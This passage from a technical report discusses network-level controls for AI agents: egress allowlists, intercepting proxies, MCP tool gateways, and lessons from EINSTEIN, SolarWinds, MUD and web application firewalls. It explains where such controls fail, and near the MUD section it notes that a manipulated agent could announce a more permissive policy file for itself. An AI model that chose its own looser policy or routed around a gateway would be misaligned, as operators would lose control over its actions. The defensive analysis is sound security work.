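- More than 60% allowed outgoing peer-to-peer file sharing.
- More than 60% had a rule that allowed any service to any destination from at least some computers.
- 42% let outsiders reach Microsoft's NetBIOS services, which several internet worms had used to spread.

Wool thought outgoing traffic looked worse than incoming traffic, and an agent's requests are outgoing. An operator who puts the GitLab agent on an existing company network therefore shouldn't assume that the firewall restricts the agent. A rule that allows any service to any destination can undo a careful egress allowlist if it covers the agent's machine.

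Errors of this kind can last for years because a rule that permits too much doesn't disrupt anyone's work, so nobody notices it. If a rule blocks legitimate work, somebody complains the same day.

More complex rule sets had more errors. For a Check Point firewall, Wool defined complexity as

*C* = rules × interfaces + objects

where interfaces are the firewall's connections to different networks and objects are the named addresses and groups that the rules refer to. For a Cisco firewall, *C* is the number of lines in the configuration file minus 50, to allow for standard text. The number of errors is then roughly

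*E* ≈ 8 · log₁₀(*C*) − 10

The median Check Point values were 79 rules, 4 interfaces and 572 objects. A firewall with those values has a complexity of 888, and the formula predicts that it has about 14 of the 36 errors. The formula predicts about eight more for a firewall ten times as complex.

Wool concluded that a company should give a new part of its network its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one. The formula supports this only in part. One firewall with a complexity of 10,000 would have about 22 errors, while ten with a complexity of 1,000 would have about 14 each. Each part of the network would be better protected, but staff would have more rule sets to correct.

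This favours a short policy for each agent over one long list for the whole company, provided a central system distributes the policies, as Tran and colleagues propose. Otherwise the company would have to maintain each policy separately. A mistake in a shared template would reach every agent, but staff could correct it everywhere at once.

The larger study found no decrease in errors with newer firewall software from either vendor, although Wool's smaller 2004 study of 37 Check Point rule sets had found slightly fewer errors with later versions. The larger study's technical report, *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), attributes the lack of improvement to the errors' dependence on basic filtering, which had hardly changed between versions. If so, a company that replaces an old firewall with a modern gateway and copies its rules across will also copy the errors.

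The percentages may not generalize. Wool obtained the rule sets from companies that used auditing software made by AlgoSec, where Wool was a co-founder and chief technology officer. As Wool acknowledges in the 2010 study, companies that buy such software may have unusually complicated or neglected firewalls. The 84 rule sets are also a very small sample of hundreds of thousands of firewalls. Services such as NetBIOS matter less to an agent's operator than they did to a network administrator in 2005. The link between complexity and errors is more likely to have lasted than the percentages.

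More recent figures point to a gap that no list of destinations can close. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that 45% of employees regularly use AI on company devices, up from 15% a year earlier, and that 67% of users reach AI services through accounts that don't belong to the company. Users submit source code to outside models more often than any other type of data.

Personal and company accounts with the same AI provider normally use the same host, so an egress allowlist that permits one also permits the other. A proxy that decrypts the request might distinguish them by their credentials. Verizon's figures cover chatbots as well as agents, so they only roughly indicate how many agents employees run on personal accounts.

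### Detecting interception from the server's side

*The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) reports how often something between browsers and websites decrypted the traffic, based on server-side measurements from 2015 and 2016.

An intercepting proxy sends the service a ClientHello from its own TLS software. This message lists the encryption methods and optional features that the software supports, in an order that varies from one program to another. The proxy usually passes on the browser's User-Agent header unchanged, however. A server can therefore detect the proxy as follows:

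1. It reads the browser's name and version from the User-Agent header.
2. It compares the ClientHello with those that this browser can produce.
3. If the ClientHello offers a feature the browser has never had, or lists features in an impossible order, some other program made the connection.
4. It compares the ClientHello with samples from known security products to identify the program.

Durumeric and colleagues generally detected proxies by looking for TLS features that the browser should not offer, rather than for missing features, since a user can turn features off. For example, none of the four major browsers had ever supported the TLS Heartbeat feature, so a connection that claimed to come from Firefox and offered Heartbeat had to come from something else. Their method misses any proxy that copies the browser's ClientHello exactly.

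They applied it to 7.75 billion handshakes at three places. The last two columns show how interception changed security, as a share of intercepted connections.

| Place | Period | Share intercepted | Less secure | Severely broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | February 2016 | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| Popular shopping sites | August and September 2015 | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% |
| Cloudflare, large US networks | May 2016 | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% |

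Two earlier studies had found far less interception: 0.2% of connections in a test on Facebook, and 0.4% in one that used advertisements.

The Cloudflare figure is the least certain. The first count was 31%, probably because many automated programs pretend to be browsers, and a false User-Agent header produces the same mismatch as a proxy. Durumeric and colleagues then removed rare ClientHello patterns and kept only large US networks that mainly served ordinary users. The Firefox update servers gave cleaner data because almost nothing except Firefox contacts them. But Firefox has its own trust store, and some antivirus programs that intercept other browsers do not intercept Firefox.

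Companies' middleboxes caused only part of this interception. Of the intercepted shopping-site connections that the researchers could match to a product, 58% passed through antivirus software on the user's computer and 35% through corporate proxies. If the unidentified connections divided the same way, corporate proxies intercepted about 2% of all connections to those sites. In the Firefox data, two patterns from Android software accounted for nearly half of the interception.

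To judge the effect on security, Durumeric and colleagues graded each connection. An A meant the connection was as good as a modern browser's, a B meant its settings were poor but open to no known attack, and a C meant it was open to a known attack. An F, labeled "severely broken" in the table, meant an attacker on the path could intercept and decrypt the session. They then compared the proxy connection's grade with the one the browser would have earned without the proxy.

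Network middleboxes did worst. Some of them add identifying headers to requests. Among shopping-site connections with these headers, interception made 62.3% less secure, left 58.1% severely broken, and improved fewer than 1%. Interception also made connections less secure in 24 of 25 networks with high interception rates in the Firefox data. Most of the 25 belonged to banks, government agencies and educational institutions. These measurements show weaknesses that attackers could have used, but not whether any did.

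### Laboratory tests of interception appliances

In early 2016, Durumeric and colleagues also tested 12 interception appliances with their default settings. They sent a browser's traffic through each one to a test site. They used the site to record which encryption methods the appliance offered, try known attacks, and present certificates that a client should reject, including expired and self-signed ones.

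Eleven of the 12 appliances made connections less secure, and five got an F. Check Point's product accepted expired certificates, and Microsoft's Threat Management Gateway did not check certificates at all. A10's and Cisco's products offered "export" ciphers, which were deliberately weakened to comply with old US export rules. Only a Blue Coat appliance, which offered the same ciphers as the browser, got an A.

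Administrators could have made many of the appliances safer, but the settings were hard to understand. In Cisco's product, they had to type the permitted ciphers into an undocumented text box that didn't list the choices. Durumeric and colleagues suspect that such poor design contributed to the bad results on live networks. Less than three weeks after they presented the study, US-CERT (2017), the US government's computer emergency team, advised organisations to weigh the pros and cons of interception products before installing them.

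The findings about weak ciphers depend heavily on old equipment. TLS 1.3 dropped the export ciphers and RC4, another weak cipher that many of the appliances offered. A new proxy built on a current TLS library should avoid most of these faults unless someone re-enables old settings.

Every intercepting proxy has to check certificates on the client's behalf, whatever the version of TLS. This check matters even more when the proxy holds an agent's credentials. If the proxy accepts a false certificate for GitLab, it will send the agent's request, with the real token attached, to an impostor.

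Durumeric and colleagues recommend that administrators test their middleboxes with public sites that present deliberately faulty certificates. To test an agent proxy this way, the operator has to add the test site to the allowlist for a few minutes, send a request to it from the agent's machine, and confirm that the proxy refuses the connection. The test is worth repeating after each update.

Services can also use the mismatch to refuse traffic. A browser agent behind an intercepting proxy still sends a browser's User-Agent header, but the ClientHello comes from the proxy. A service that blocks automated programs may take this for a bot posing as a browser. An operator could reduce the problem by choosing a proxy that copies the browser's ClientHello, or by having the agent sign its requests where the service accepts signatures.

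### How middleboxes hold back new protocols

A middlebox can also obstruct traffic that nobody meant to block. Ptacek and Newsham showed in 1998 that a middlebox can interpret traffic differently from its recipient. Some networks therefore use traffic normalizers, which rewrite ambiguous traffic so that an intrusion detection system and the recipient interpret it the same way. But a normalizer that rewrites any unusual traffic may also alter traffic that is unusual only because it is new.

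*Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?* (Honda, Nishida and colleagues, 2011) measured how often this happens to TCP, the protocol that delivers most web traffic in order and without loss. TCP packets have room for optional fields, and a computer ignores any option it doesn't recognise. Two computers should therefore be able to adopt a new feature on their own, as long as the network delivers their packets unchanged.

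Between September 2010 and April 2011, the researchers and volunteers ran a test program on 142 networks in 24 countries. It sent unusual packets to a server that the researchers controlled, and the server reported what had arrived. When the opening packet of a connection carried an unknown option, middleboxes removed the option on these shares of paths:

| Port | Usual traffic | Paths that removed the option |
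|---|---|---|
| 80 | unencrypted web | 20 of 142 (14%) |
| 443 | encrypted web | 9 of 142 (6%) |
| 34343 | none assigned | 6 of 135 (4%) |

No path dropped the connection because of the option, so a new feature would usually just fail to start. On port 80, 16 of the 20 paths that removed the option had a proxy that ended the connection and opened a new one. The proxy removed the option as a side effect, because its software did not support it. The devices most involved in the traffic therefore caused most of the removals, and an agent's tool gateway is a device of this type.

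TCP numbers the bytes it sends, and other tests found that some firewalls replace the starting number with a more random one to protect computers that choose predictable numbers. This breaks any extension that repeats a byte number inside an option if the firewall changes only one copy. When the test program acknowledged data that had not passed through the middlebox, about a quarter of the paths interfered, even on the unassigned port.

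The volunteers came mainly from Internet standards work and related research, and 41 of the 142 networks were in Japan, so the percentages may not hold for the Internet as a whole. Only 17 were company networks, and 3 of those removed the option on port 80.

Honda and colleagues concluded that engineers can still extend TCP if both ends negotiate a new feature in the opening packets and can work without it. Four years later, Paasch, an Apple engineer, warned in *Lessons learned*, based on tests of two newer TCP features, that a middlebox can accept the opening packets and then lose track of the connection. Later packets then never arrive, so a successful handshake is weak evidence that a feature works.

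Protocol ossification occurs when a protocol becomes hard to change because devices along the path depend on its present form. It also harms people who own no middlebox. The designers of TLS 1.3, for example, made its opening messages resemble those of TLS 1.2 so that existing devices would let them through. QUIC's designers encrypted most of the control information that TCP leaves readable, partly to keep middleboxes from depending on it. Middlebox interference has thus encouraged the encryption that now hides traffic from enforcement points.

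Agent gateways could do the same to MCP and similar protocols. A policy that ends with "refuse everything else" blocks unfamiliar messages on purpose, which is the right default for security. But a gateway that rebuilt each request from the fields it knew would omit the two headers that MCP has required since July 2026, and a server on the new version could reject the request.

Silently removing a field can be worse than refusing the message. Suppose a future version of MCP added a field for simulating a tool's action without carrying it out. If a gateway removed the unknown field and forwarded the rest, a simulated deletion would become a real one. A gateway that does not recognize part of a message should return an error identifying the problem, so that the agent's software can fall back to an older version of the protocol and the operator can update the gateway.

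Gateways may hinder changes to MCP less than middleboxes hindered changes to TCP. The middleboxes that Honda and colleagues measured were mostly invisible to the computers on either side, which had no reliable way to detect why a feature had failed. An agent connects to a tool gateway explicitly, so the two can agree on a protocol version, and the company that runs the gateway notices when its own agents stop working. The greater risk comes from popular gateways that their owners seldom update. If enough companies used such a gateway, MCP's designers would have to avoid whatever it rejected.

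### Attacks through edge appliances

Edge appliances, such as firewalls and the VPN gateways that let remote employees into a company's network, sit where the network meets the internet. Many have to accept connections from strangers to function. An attacker who exploits a flaw in one may get inside the network it was supposed to protect.

Such attacks have become more common. Edge devices and VPNs were the target in 22% of the attacks that exploited a software flaw in Verizon's 2025 report, up from 3% the year before, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Exploited flaws began 20% of the breaches the report analyzed, so roughly 4% of the breaches began with an attack on an edge device or VPN.

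The 2026 report, which analyses more than 22,000 breaches, measures something slightly different, the share of breaches involving network devices, including routers, intrusion detection systems and firewalls. Verizon found that this share rose from 1.5% to 5%. The 1.5% is apparently a recount, since the 2025 report gave 0.3% and Verizon has since moved cases involving remote access into this category. The increase is large from either starting figure, though most breaches still involve servers and people.

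Exploited flaws of all kinds were the most common way in, accounting for 31% of breaches in the 2026 report. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on investigations by its security firm Mandiant, gives a similar figure of 32% of intrusions in 2025. However, SecurityWeek reported that the three flaws Mandiant found attackers using most often were in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft, so the rise in exploited flaws is not mainly due to edge appliances.

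Companies are slow to repair such flaws. SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*, on the 2025 report, reports that companies had fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws in these devices, and took a median of 32 days. The 2026 report covers known exploited flaws in all software, as listed by the US government. Companies fully fixed 26% of these, down from 38%, and the median time rose from 32 to 43 days. The number of flaws to fix also grew by about half.

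Even in the best recent year, around 60% of the flaws on the list were still open a week after detection. Verizon suggests that this may be close to the best companies can do with their present resources. In announcing the report, Verizon also said that AI was shortening the time attackers need from months to hours.

Some devices never get fixed because their maker has stopped supporting them. Between June and October 2025, Verizon's scans found 45,000 to 50,000 such cellular routers with management pages open to the internet. Attackers use devices like these to relay attacks on other targets. An agent gateway also needs a management page, which the operator should make unreachable from both the internet and the agents.

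How far these figures apply to an agent gateway depends on where it sits in the network. A forward proxy beside the agent only needs to accept connections from the agent, so an outsider can reach it only through the agent or a service's reply. A reverse proxy in front of a public service and a gateway that a vendor hosts on the internet are both as exposed as any edge appliance.

Staff may put off updates that interrupt the agents, so late patching is a risk in every position. A spare proxy helps because it can carry the traffic during an update, as it can during an outage.

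## Audits of security programmes that relied on the network

Governments and companies used the network path for protection long before they had AI agents, usually because they could not secure the endpoints. The US government monitored traffic for agencies whose computers it did not manage. Researchers proposed using the network to protect cheap connected devices because many would never get a software update. Website owners filtered incoming requests to protect software they could not fix in time.

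Network controls can fail because traffic takes another route, because the enforcement point cannot read the traffic, or because it reads the traffic but does not detect the harm. Each cause needs its own remedy. For example, a better detection rule has no effect on a connection that bypasses the proxy.

### How EINSTEIN gathered traffic

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started EINSTEIN in 2003 to monitor traffic between civilian federal agencies and the internet. Sensors can only check traffic that passes them, so having more connections made monitoring harder. In November 2007 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets policy for federal agencies, announced the Trusted Internet Connections initiative. Agencies had to reduce their external connections and send their traffic through approved gateways, which they could run themselves or obtain from another agency or an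 internet provider. DHS put its sensors at these gateways.

EINSTEIN grew in three stages:

| Version | First used | Function |
|---|---|---|
| EINSTEIN 1 | 2003 | Records the addresses, ports, protocol and time of each connection |
| EINSTEIN 2 | 2008 | Compares traffic with signatures, which are patterns typical of known attacks, and raises an alert |
| EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated | 2013 | Blocks traffic that matches signs of known attacks |

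Only the last of these was an enforcement point. It ran at the agencies' internet providers, and the government gave those providers classified information about attackers.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined EINSTEIN between 2014 and 2016. According to GAO's *Information Security* (2016), EINSTEIN had 228 detection sensors and more than 9,000 signatures, with about 2,300 active at any time. DHS had spent over $1.2 billion on the whole programme by the end of fiscal year 2014.

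### What the 2016 audit found

All 23 agencies that had to use EINSTEIN's detection service sent it some traffic. GAO looked more closely at five agencies, and four of them reported that some of their traffic never reached a sensor. They gave these reasons:

- The sensors lacked capacity.
- Outside business partners had direct connections to the agency's network.
- Some links between agencies did not pass through an internet gateway.
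- Some communication used encrypted channels.
- Agencies had backup lines that they seldom used.

Agencies had built these routes for ordinary reasons, so an attacker did not need to devise a way out. A company that adds a gateway for its agents will probably find similar routes, such as an old direct link to a supplier.

Nobody was clearly responsible for closing these gaps. DHS officials told GAO that each agency had to route its own traffic and that advising agencies on routing was not DHS's job. Agencies did not have to tell DHS when their networks changed. GAO concluded that DHS could not know whether it was receiving all the traffic an agency meant to send. A company has the same problem if one team runs the agent gateway, other teams run the agents, and nobody is assigned to compare the two.

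EINSTEIN also could not check all the traffic that reached it. DHS had no signatures for threats in some types of traffic, partly because it did not know which types each agency used, and encryption further limited what EINSTEIN could check.

Even in traffic that the sensors could read, EINSTEIN lacked signatures for attacks on most of the vulnerabilities GAO checked. The audit's best-known figure is that EINSTEIN had at least partial coverage of 29 out of 489 vulnerabilities, or about 6%. These were published in 2014 and affected five common programs, including Adobe Flash, Internet Explorer and Java. Coverage for individual programs ranged from 1.2% to 80%.

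The 6% figure makes the system look somewhat worse than it was. DHS replied that it had never intended to cover every vulnerability, that agencies had their own detection systems, and that EINSTEIN was mainly for attacks by foreign states. GAO also assessed EINSTEIN for that purpose, using 12 advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who return repeatedly), and found that its signatures gave reasonable coverage of eight and partial coverage of four. But DHS used only signatures, so EINSTEIN could not recognise an attack that nobody had yet described.

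Blocking was less advanced than detection. Only 5 of the 23 agencies were receiving the service, and it covered just email and DNS lookups, not the content of web traffic. DHS had originally planned to install its own equipment at internet providers and protect all types of traffic, but dropped the plan in 2012 because of the cost. Other obstacles were administrative:

- Seven agencies had not signed the necessary agreement with DHS.
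- Some internet providers could not yet supply the service.
- Agencies whose email ran in a commercial cloud had no easy way to route it through the filter.
- Agencies worried that a filter would interrupt email they depended on.

DHS also had no measure of how accurately EINSTEIN detected or blocked attacks, so it could not say how useful the system was. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that now runs the system, reports in its description, *EINSTEIN*, that EINSTEIN 2 raises about 30,000 alerts on a typical day. That count does not show how many alerts were real attacks or how many attacks raised no alert. A count of the requests that an agent gateway refuses has the same limitation.

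### Later audits

The Federal Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2015 required agencies to use EINSTEIN's capabilities on all information travelling between their systems and any non-agency system. GAO later reviewed the same 23 civilian agencies and judged in *Information Security* (2018) that many had not effectively implemented the government's approach to security.

GAO reports that DHS had improved the tool for managing signatures, begun to add support for IPv6 (the newer system of internet addresses), and started work on detecting unusual behaviour without a signature. But 13 agencies said that some of their traffic still did not flow through EINSTEIN, and only 15 used all three of its main capabilities, according to FCW's *GAO* (2018), a news report on the audit. EINSTEIN also still had trouble with encrypted traffic and with traffic from industrial control systems.

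This is evidence that complete mediation is hard to achieve. The government had a legal mandate, a large budget and a separate programme to reduce the number of network exits, yet after more than ten years over half of the agencies still had traffic that avoided the sensors. A single company has fewer exits and can change its network more easily, but it has no reason to assume that an instruction to use the gateway will be enough.

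### The SolarWinds intrusion

In 2020 attackers used a malicious version of SolarWinds Orion, a network management program, to break into government agencies and companies. The malicious version potentially exposed nearly 18,000 organisations, though the attackers exploited far fewer. Senator Ron Wyden asked why EINSTEIN had not detected the malware contacting the attackers.

CISA (2021) replied that no network defenders had known what to look for during the intrusions. A CISA system at two internet providers, which used machine learning instead of signatures to look for suspicious traffic, also failed to detect the malware, as did commercial products of this type.

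EINSTEIN became useful once private companies had supplied the signs of the attack that it had been missing. CISA then searched EINSTEIN 1's connection records for those signs and found suspicious traffic at a handful of agencies. Federal News Network's *How CISA limited the impact of the SolarWinds attack* reports that a CISA official credited this search with helping to identify further victims. At those agencies, then, EINSTEIN had kept a usable record of the traffic but had not recognised it as suspicious.

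A much simpler rule, blocking all outgoing connections at the firewall, would have neutralised the malware, as CISA agreed. Wyden's office had learned from SolarWinds' chief executive that servers running Orion did not need to contact unknown servers on the internet. CISA had seen victims with such a firewall whose attackers got no further, but it cautioned that the measure would not stop every type of intrusion and that some agencies might need those connections.

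For controlling agents, it matters that a signature system can block only attacks identified in advance, whereas an egress allowlist blocks all outbound traffic the operator has not permitted. To write the allowlist, the operator only has to know what the program legitimately needs, which is a short list for a network-management server or the GitLab agent.

An allowlist would have done less to stop the later stages, when the attackers abused the systems that check users' identities and took email from Microsoft's cloud. Someone who can log in to a cloud service as an employee may be able to do so from any network, without sending requests through the victim's firewall.

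### What replaced EINSTEIN

CISA concluded that it needed to monitor servers and workstations inside agencies' networks, where attackers were now most active. It added that encryption had left EINSTEIN 2 without the visibility it needed. Congress gave the agency $650 million, which CISA said would speed up the move to monitoring inside networks.

CISA next requested $424.9 million for 2024 for a Cyber Analytics and Data System, which would combine information from several sources and give analysts better tools to search it (Federal News Network, 2023). The system would analyse data but not control traffic. DHS OIG, the department's inspector general, had asked CISA for a long-term plan that settled who would own, run and maintain its data analysis.

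CISA has since retired EINSTEIN 3 Accelerated, the version that blocked traffic, but says the two older versions are still in operation, so the programme still records connections. Such records are useful even when nobody recognises an attack at the time, so an agent's operator has good reason to log permitted requests as well as refused ones.

### Moving checks to the application

In January 2022, the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-22-09, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), told federal agencies to stop relying on the network perimeter for security and set targets for them to meet by the end of fiscal year 2024. Under zero trust, a request is not treated as safe just because it comes from inside the network. The system must check the user, the device and the resource requested each time someone seeks access.

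Under the older approach, an attacker who gets past the single outer barrier can move from one system to the next. Young therefore wanted agencies to isolate their systems from each other and have users log in to applications instead of networks. Agencies had to treat every application as if it were open to the internet. Each also had a year to choose at least one moderately sensitive internal system and make it usable over the public internet.

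Young distinguishes coarse authorisation, such as deciding who may open an application, from fine authorisation, which determines access to particular data. Separate tools can handle coarse authorisation, leaving fine authorisation to the application. This is close to the end-to-end argument, and it likewise supports using narrow tokens for GitLab where they exist.

Under the OMB zero trust policy set out in Young's memorandum, agencies may decrypt traffic on its way through the network but do not have to. They must weigh the benefits against the danger of a device that many systems trust, since attackers can compromise monitoring tools too. The memorandum cites measurements by Durumeric and colleagues of how interception products weakened encryption.

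Young warns especially against fixed keys that can decrypt traffic across a whole agency, because an attacker who held such a key even briefly would defeat the encryption everywhere. Agencies should instead rely heavily on protocols that resist bulk decryption, such as TLS 1.3. They can still analyse the visible details of traffic they do not decrypt.

According to the memorandum, deep inspection suits applications that guard sensitive data and have few clients and destinations, all predictable in advance. It is a poor fit for staff networks, where many people use many devices to reach constantly changing destinations. Any inspection device should have only the access it needs.

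By this test, a proxy that serves only the GitLab agent is a good place to decrypt traffic, but one that intercepts the whole company's web browsing to find agents is a poor one. The operator can reduce the risk further by creating a separate certificate authority for the agents' machines. Anyone who stole its key could then impersonate websites only to the agents.

The strategy assumes that somebody can improve the application. Young acknowledges that mainframes and some connected devices may be unable to run modern monitoring software and may need other defences. For an old system that is considered too risky to change, like the stock database, a reverse proxy that checks each user and request can provide some of the benefit.

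### Connected devices that nobody can patch

Cheap cameras, plugs and light bulbs are extreme examples of endpoints that cannot be modified. Their owners cannot change the software, their makers may stop issuing updates, and many have too little memory or computing power to run security software.

In *Handling a trillion (unfixable) flaws on a billion devices* (2015), Yu and colleagues argued for using the network to protect such devices. They argued that antivirus software and patches did not suit devices with weak hardware and careless makers. They also thought that ordinary firewalls would need to change, because connected devices affect each other and their surroundings. For example, a command to switch on an oven may be harmless when somebody is at home but dangerous when the house is empty. The enforcement point would therefore have to consider the context of each command, and the network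 would need a way to recognise normal and hostile traffic for thousands of products. A follow-up project at Carnegie Mellon University, described in CPS-VO's *TWC*, ran from 2016 to 2020.

Barrera, Molloy and Huang (2017), in *IDIoT*, shared this pessimism about makers. They expected that defences needing a maker's cooperation would not protect most devices, and doubted that regulation would work much better. They proposed instead a system that enforces rules in the network. This is plausible because many consumer devices have predictable traffic, so an observer can work out what traffic a device needs and block the rest.

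### Manufacturer Usage Description

The IETF chose a method that does depend on makers. Under Lear, Droms and Romascanu (2019), in *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification*, the maker of a device publishes a file that lists the connections the device needs. The standard, usually called MUD, works as follows:

1. When the device joins a network, it announces the web address of its file, for example while requesting an IP address.
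2. The router or switch passes this address to a program called the MUD manager.
3. The manager downloads the file from the maker's server and checks it.
4. The manager turns the description into rules for the local network equipment.

One example in the standard is a light bulb that people control through an online service. The bulb has no reason to contact a news site or a printer. With an invented host name, its rules might be:

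```
allow   bulb to control.example.com       port 443
allow   bulb to local DNS and time servers
refuse  everything else
```

An attacker who took over the bulb could not use it to flood a stranger's website or explore the owner's other devices. A printer needs slightly different rules. Anyone may send it print jobs, but only computers on the local network may open its management page.

Lear and colleagues caution that the file contains suggestions, and the network's administrator decides how to apply them. They add that the rules can reduce the harm from a flaw but never remove the need to fix it. The rules are also meant more to protect the device than to protect others from it.

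Tests of MUD have mainly shown that it is feasible. NIST published a guide in 2021 with four working demonstrations for homes and small businesses. In *Clear as MUD*, Hamza and colleagues (2018) generated MUD descriptions for 28 consumer devices from recordings of their traffic. Neither measured how many real attacks MUD would prevent in people's homes.

Adoption of MUD seems to have been slow. Nobody appears to have published a reliable count of products that support it, but researchers had to generate descriptions themselves, which suggests that few makers supplied them. The likely reason, given in the standard, is that a maker has little incentive to supply a description unless networks refuse devices without one. Networks can't easily do that while most devices lack them.

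The three causes of failure look different here than they did with EINSTEIN:

- **Not routed.** Two devices on the same home network can often communicate without passing through the router, so rules at the router miss this traffic. The switch or wireless access point has to enforce them too.
- **Not readable.** MUD rules use addresses, ports and host names, so encrypted content does little harm. Rules that depend on host names can still go wrong if the device looks up names through a service that the local network cannot observe.
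- **Not understood.** If an attacker steals the owner's password for the online service, the command to unlock a door arrives from a permitted host over a permitted connection. MUD has no rule about what the command does.

### Describing an agent in advance

Lear and colleagues exclude general-purpose computers from MUD because a manufacturer cannot foresee what people will do with them. They also exclude devices that have few uses but communicate very widely. An agent that researches any question or shops on any website poses the same problem, because its destinations depend on the task.

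Hamza and colleagues had encountered a mild version of this in a voice assistant. Its owner could add functions after buying it, and each might contact servers that the maker did not know about. Agents that acquire tools while running are a more extreme case.

The network destinations of a narrow agent are easier to describe than those of the software it is built from. The company that sells a coding agent cannot list its customers' servers, but the operator of the GitLab agent needs to list only two destinations, the model's provider and GitLab. The standard allows this because it uses "manufacturer" loosely to mean whichever organisation can state the intended use, which may be the firm that assembled the system.

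For a broader agent, the description would have to apply to each task instead of the product. A request to compare three named suppliers implies a short list of websites, and the next request may imply a different list. A person or a system separate from the agent must write each list before the agent reads any outside text. CELLMATE's errors in choosing policies suggest that such lists would sometimes be wrong.

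The agent must also not be able to choose its own description. A light bulb normally announces the correct address because its maker built it to, but a manipulated agent that can run code might announce the address of a more permissive file. An administrator can prevent this by tying the description to the agent's certificate or its connection to the network. MUD already allows this for older devices that cannot announce an address.

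Even a correct MUD file for the GitLab agent would be no more fine-grained than an egress allowlist, so it would permit all four requests in the example. The agent sitemaps that CELLMATE uses also describe operations, but each covers a service rather than an agent, so it would complement a description of the agent's destinations.

### Virtual patching

A web application firewall is a reverse proxy that searches incoming web requests for signs of an attack. When someone discovers a flaw in a web application, the firewall's operator can add a rule that blocks requests meant to exploit it, which is called virtual patching. The flaw remains, but the harmful requests should no longer reach the application, which gives the owner time to test and install the real fix.

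Virtual patching gives companies time, which they need because they are slow to fix even flaws that attackers are known to exploit. It is also attractive when the owner does not know where the faulty software is.

Both conditions applied in December 2021, when a flaw became public in Log4j, a component that many Java programs use to write logs. An attacker could take control of a server by getting it to log specially written text. Log4j was built into so many products that companies needed days or weeks just to find their copies. Firewall providers issued rules within about a day, and customers could turn them on without changing their applications.

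Attackers soon wrote the same instruction in other forms that Log4j still processed, and providers had to broaden their rules repeatedly. The rules blocked the simplest and most common attempts, which gave companies time to make a full repair, but a company that relied on the rules alone remained at risk.

Virtual patches fail for the same three reasons as the other systems:

| Cause | How it arises | Remedy |
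|---|---|---|
| Not routed | A caller reaches the application without going through the firewall | Let the application accept connections only from the firewall |
| Not readable | A request is longer than the part the firewall examines | Refuse longer requests, or examine more |
| Not understood | The firewall and the application interpret a request differently | Refuse requests that do not follow the standard |

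Even well-placed firewalls could miss Log4j attacks because of the route the dangerous text took. It could arrive in an email or a file, or a front-end program that was not vulnerable could pass it to a vulnerable one inside the network, which logged it later.

Cloudflare ran into the limit on length in December 2025, while protecting customers from a serious flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. Its firewall inspected only the first 128 kilobytes of a request's body, but many of the affected applications accepted up to a megabyte. Cloudflare began raising its limit to match. A related change then triggered an old software fault, and customers responsible for about 28% of the web traffic it handled suffered errors for about 25 minutes. Emergency firewall rules carry a similar risk, because people make them under pressure on a device that everything depends on.

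### Misses and false alarms

Firewalls and the applications behind them often interpret the same request differently. In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani and colleagues (2025) automatically generated unusual requests and tested them against five well-known firewalls, including those of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare. They confirmed 1,207 variants in which such a difference let through an attack that the firewall would normally block. The variants changed only the parts of the request around the attack.

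The 1,207 variants show that a correct rule can still fail because of the parser in front of it. The count is not a miss rate, since many variants are closely related and it does not measure how often attackers use them. Akhavani and colleagues also built a proxy that strictly enforces the web standards, and it corrected or blocked every variant they had found. An agent's operator can be similarly strict, because the agent's own software normally produces well-formed requests and nobody needs the gateway to tolerate odd ones.

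The opposite error is to block legitimate requests. The Core Rule Set, a free collection of firewall rules from the security foundation OWASP, lets operators choose among four "paranoia levels". Higher levels detect more attacks but raise more false alarms. When the project introduced the levels in 2016, it reported more than 90% fewer false alarms in a standard installation, largely because it had moved the most troublesome rules to the higher levels. Those rules had also caught some attacks, so an operator who stays at the lowest level misses more of them.

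Even a low rate of false alarms can be disruptive. If a firewall wrongly blocks one in a thousand legitimate requests and a site receives a million a day, a thousand requests fail each day. GitLab would be especially hard to protect with general rules because programmers discuss code in their comments. A comment that quotes a database query or shell command to explain a fault can look just like an injection attack.

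A virtual patch for a single flaw can avoid most of these problems by applying only to the path and field where the flaw is. If a company runs its own GitLab and learns that one import function has a serious flaw, its firewall could block every request to that function until the company upgrades. This would inconvenience a few people, but the firewall would not need to detect attacks.

The patch is supposed to be temporary. EINSTEIN's staff had to decide how long to keep each signature active, and large and small agencies could need different lengths of time. The old stock database has no upgrade coming, so the company would have to maintain the rule for as long as the database runs, and someone would have to remember why the rule is there.
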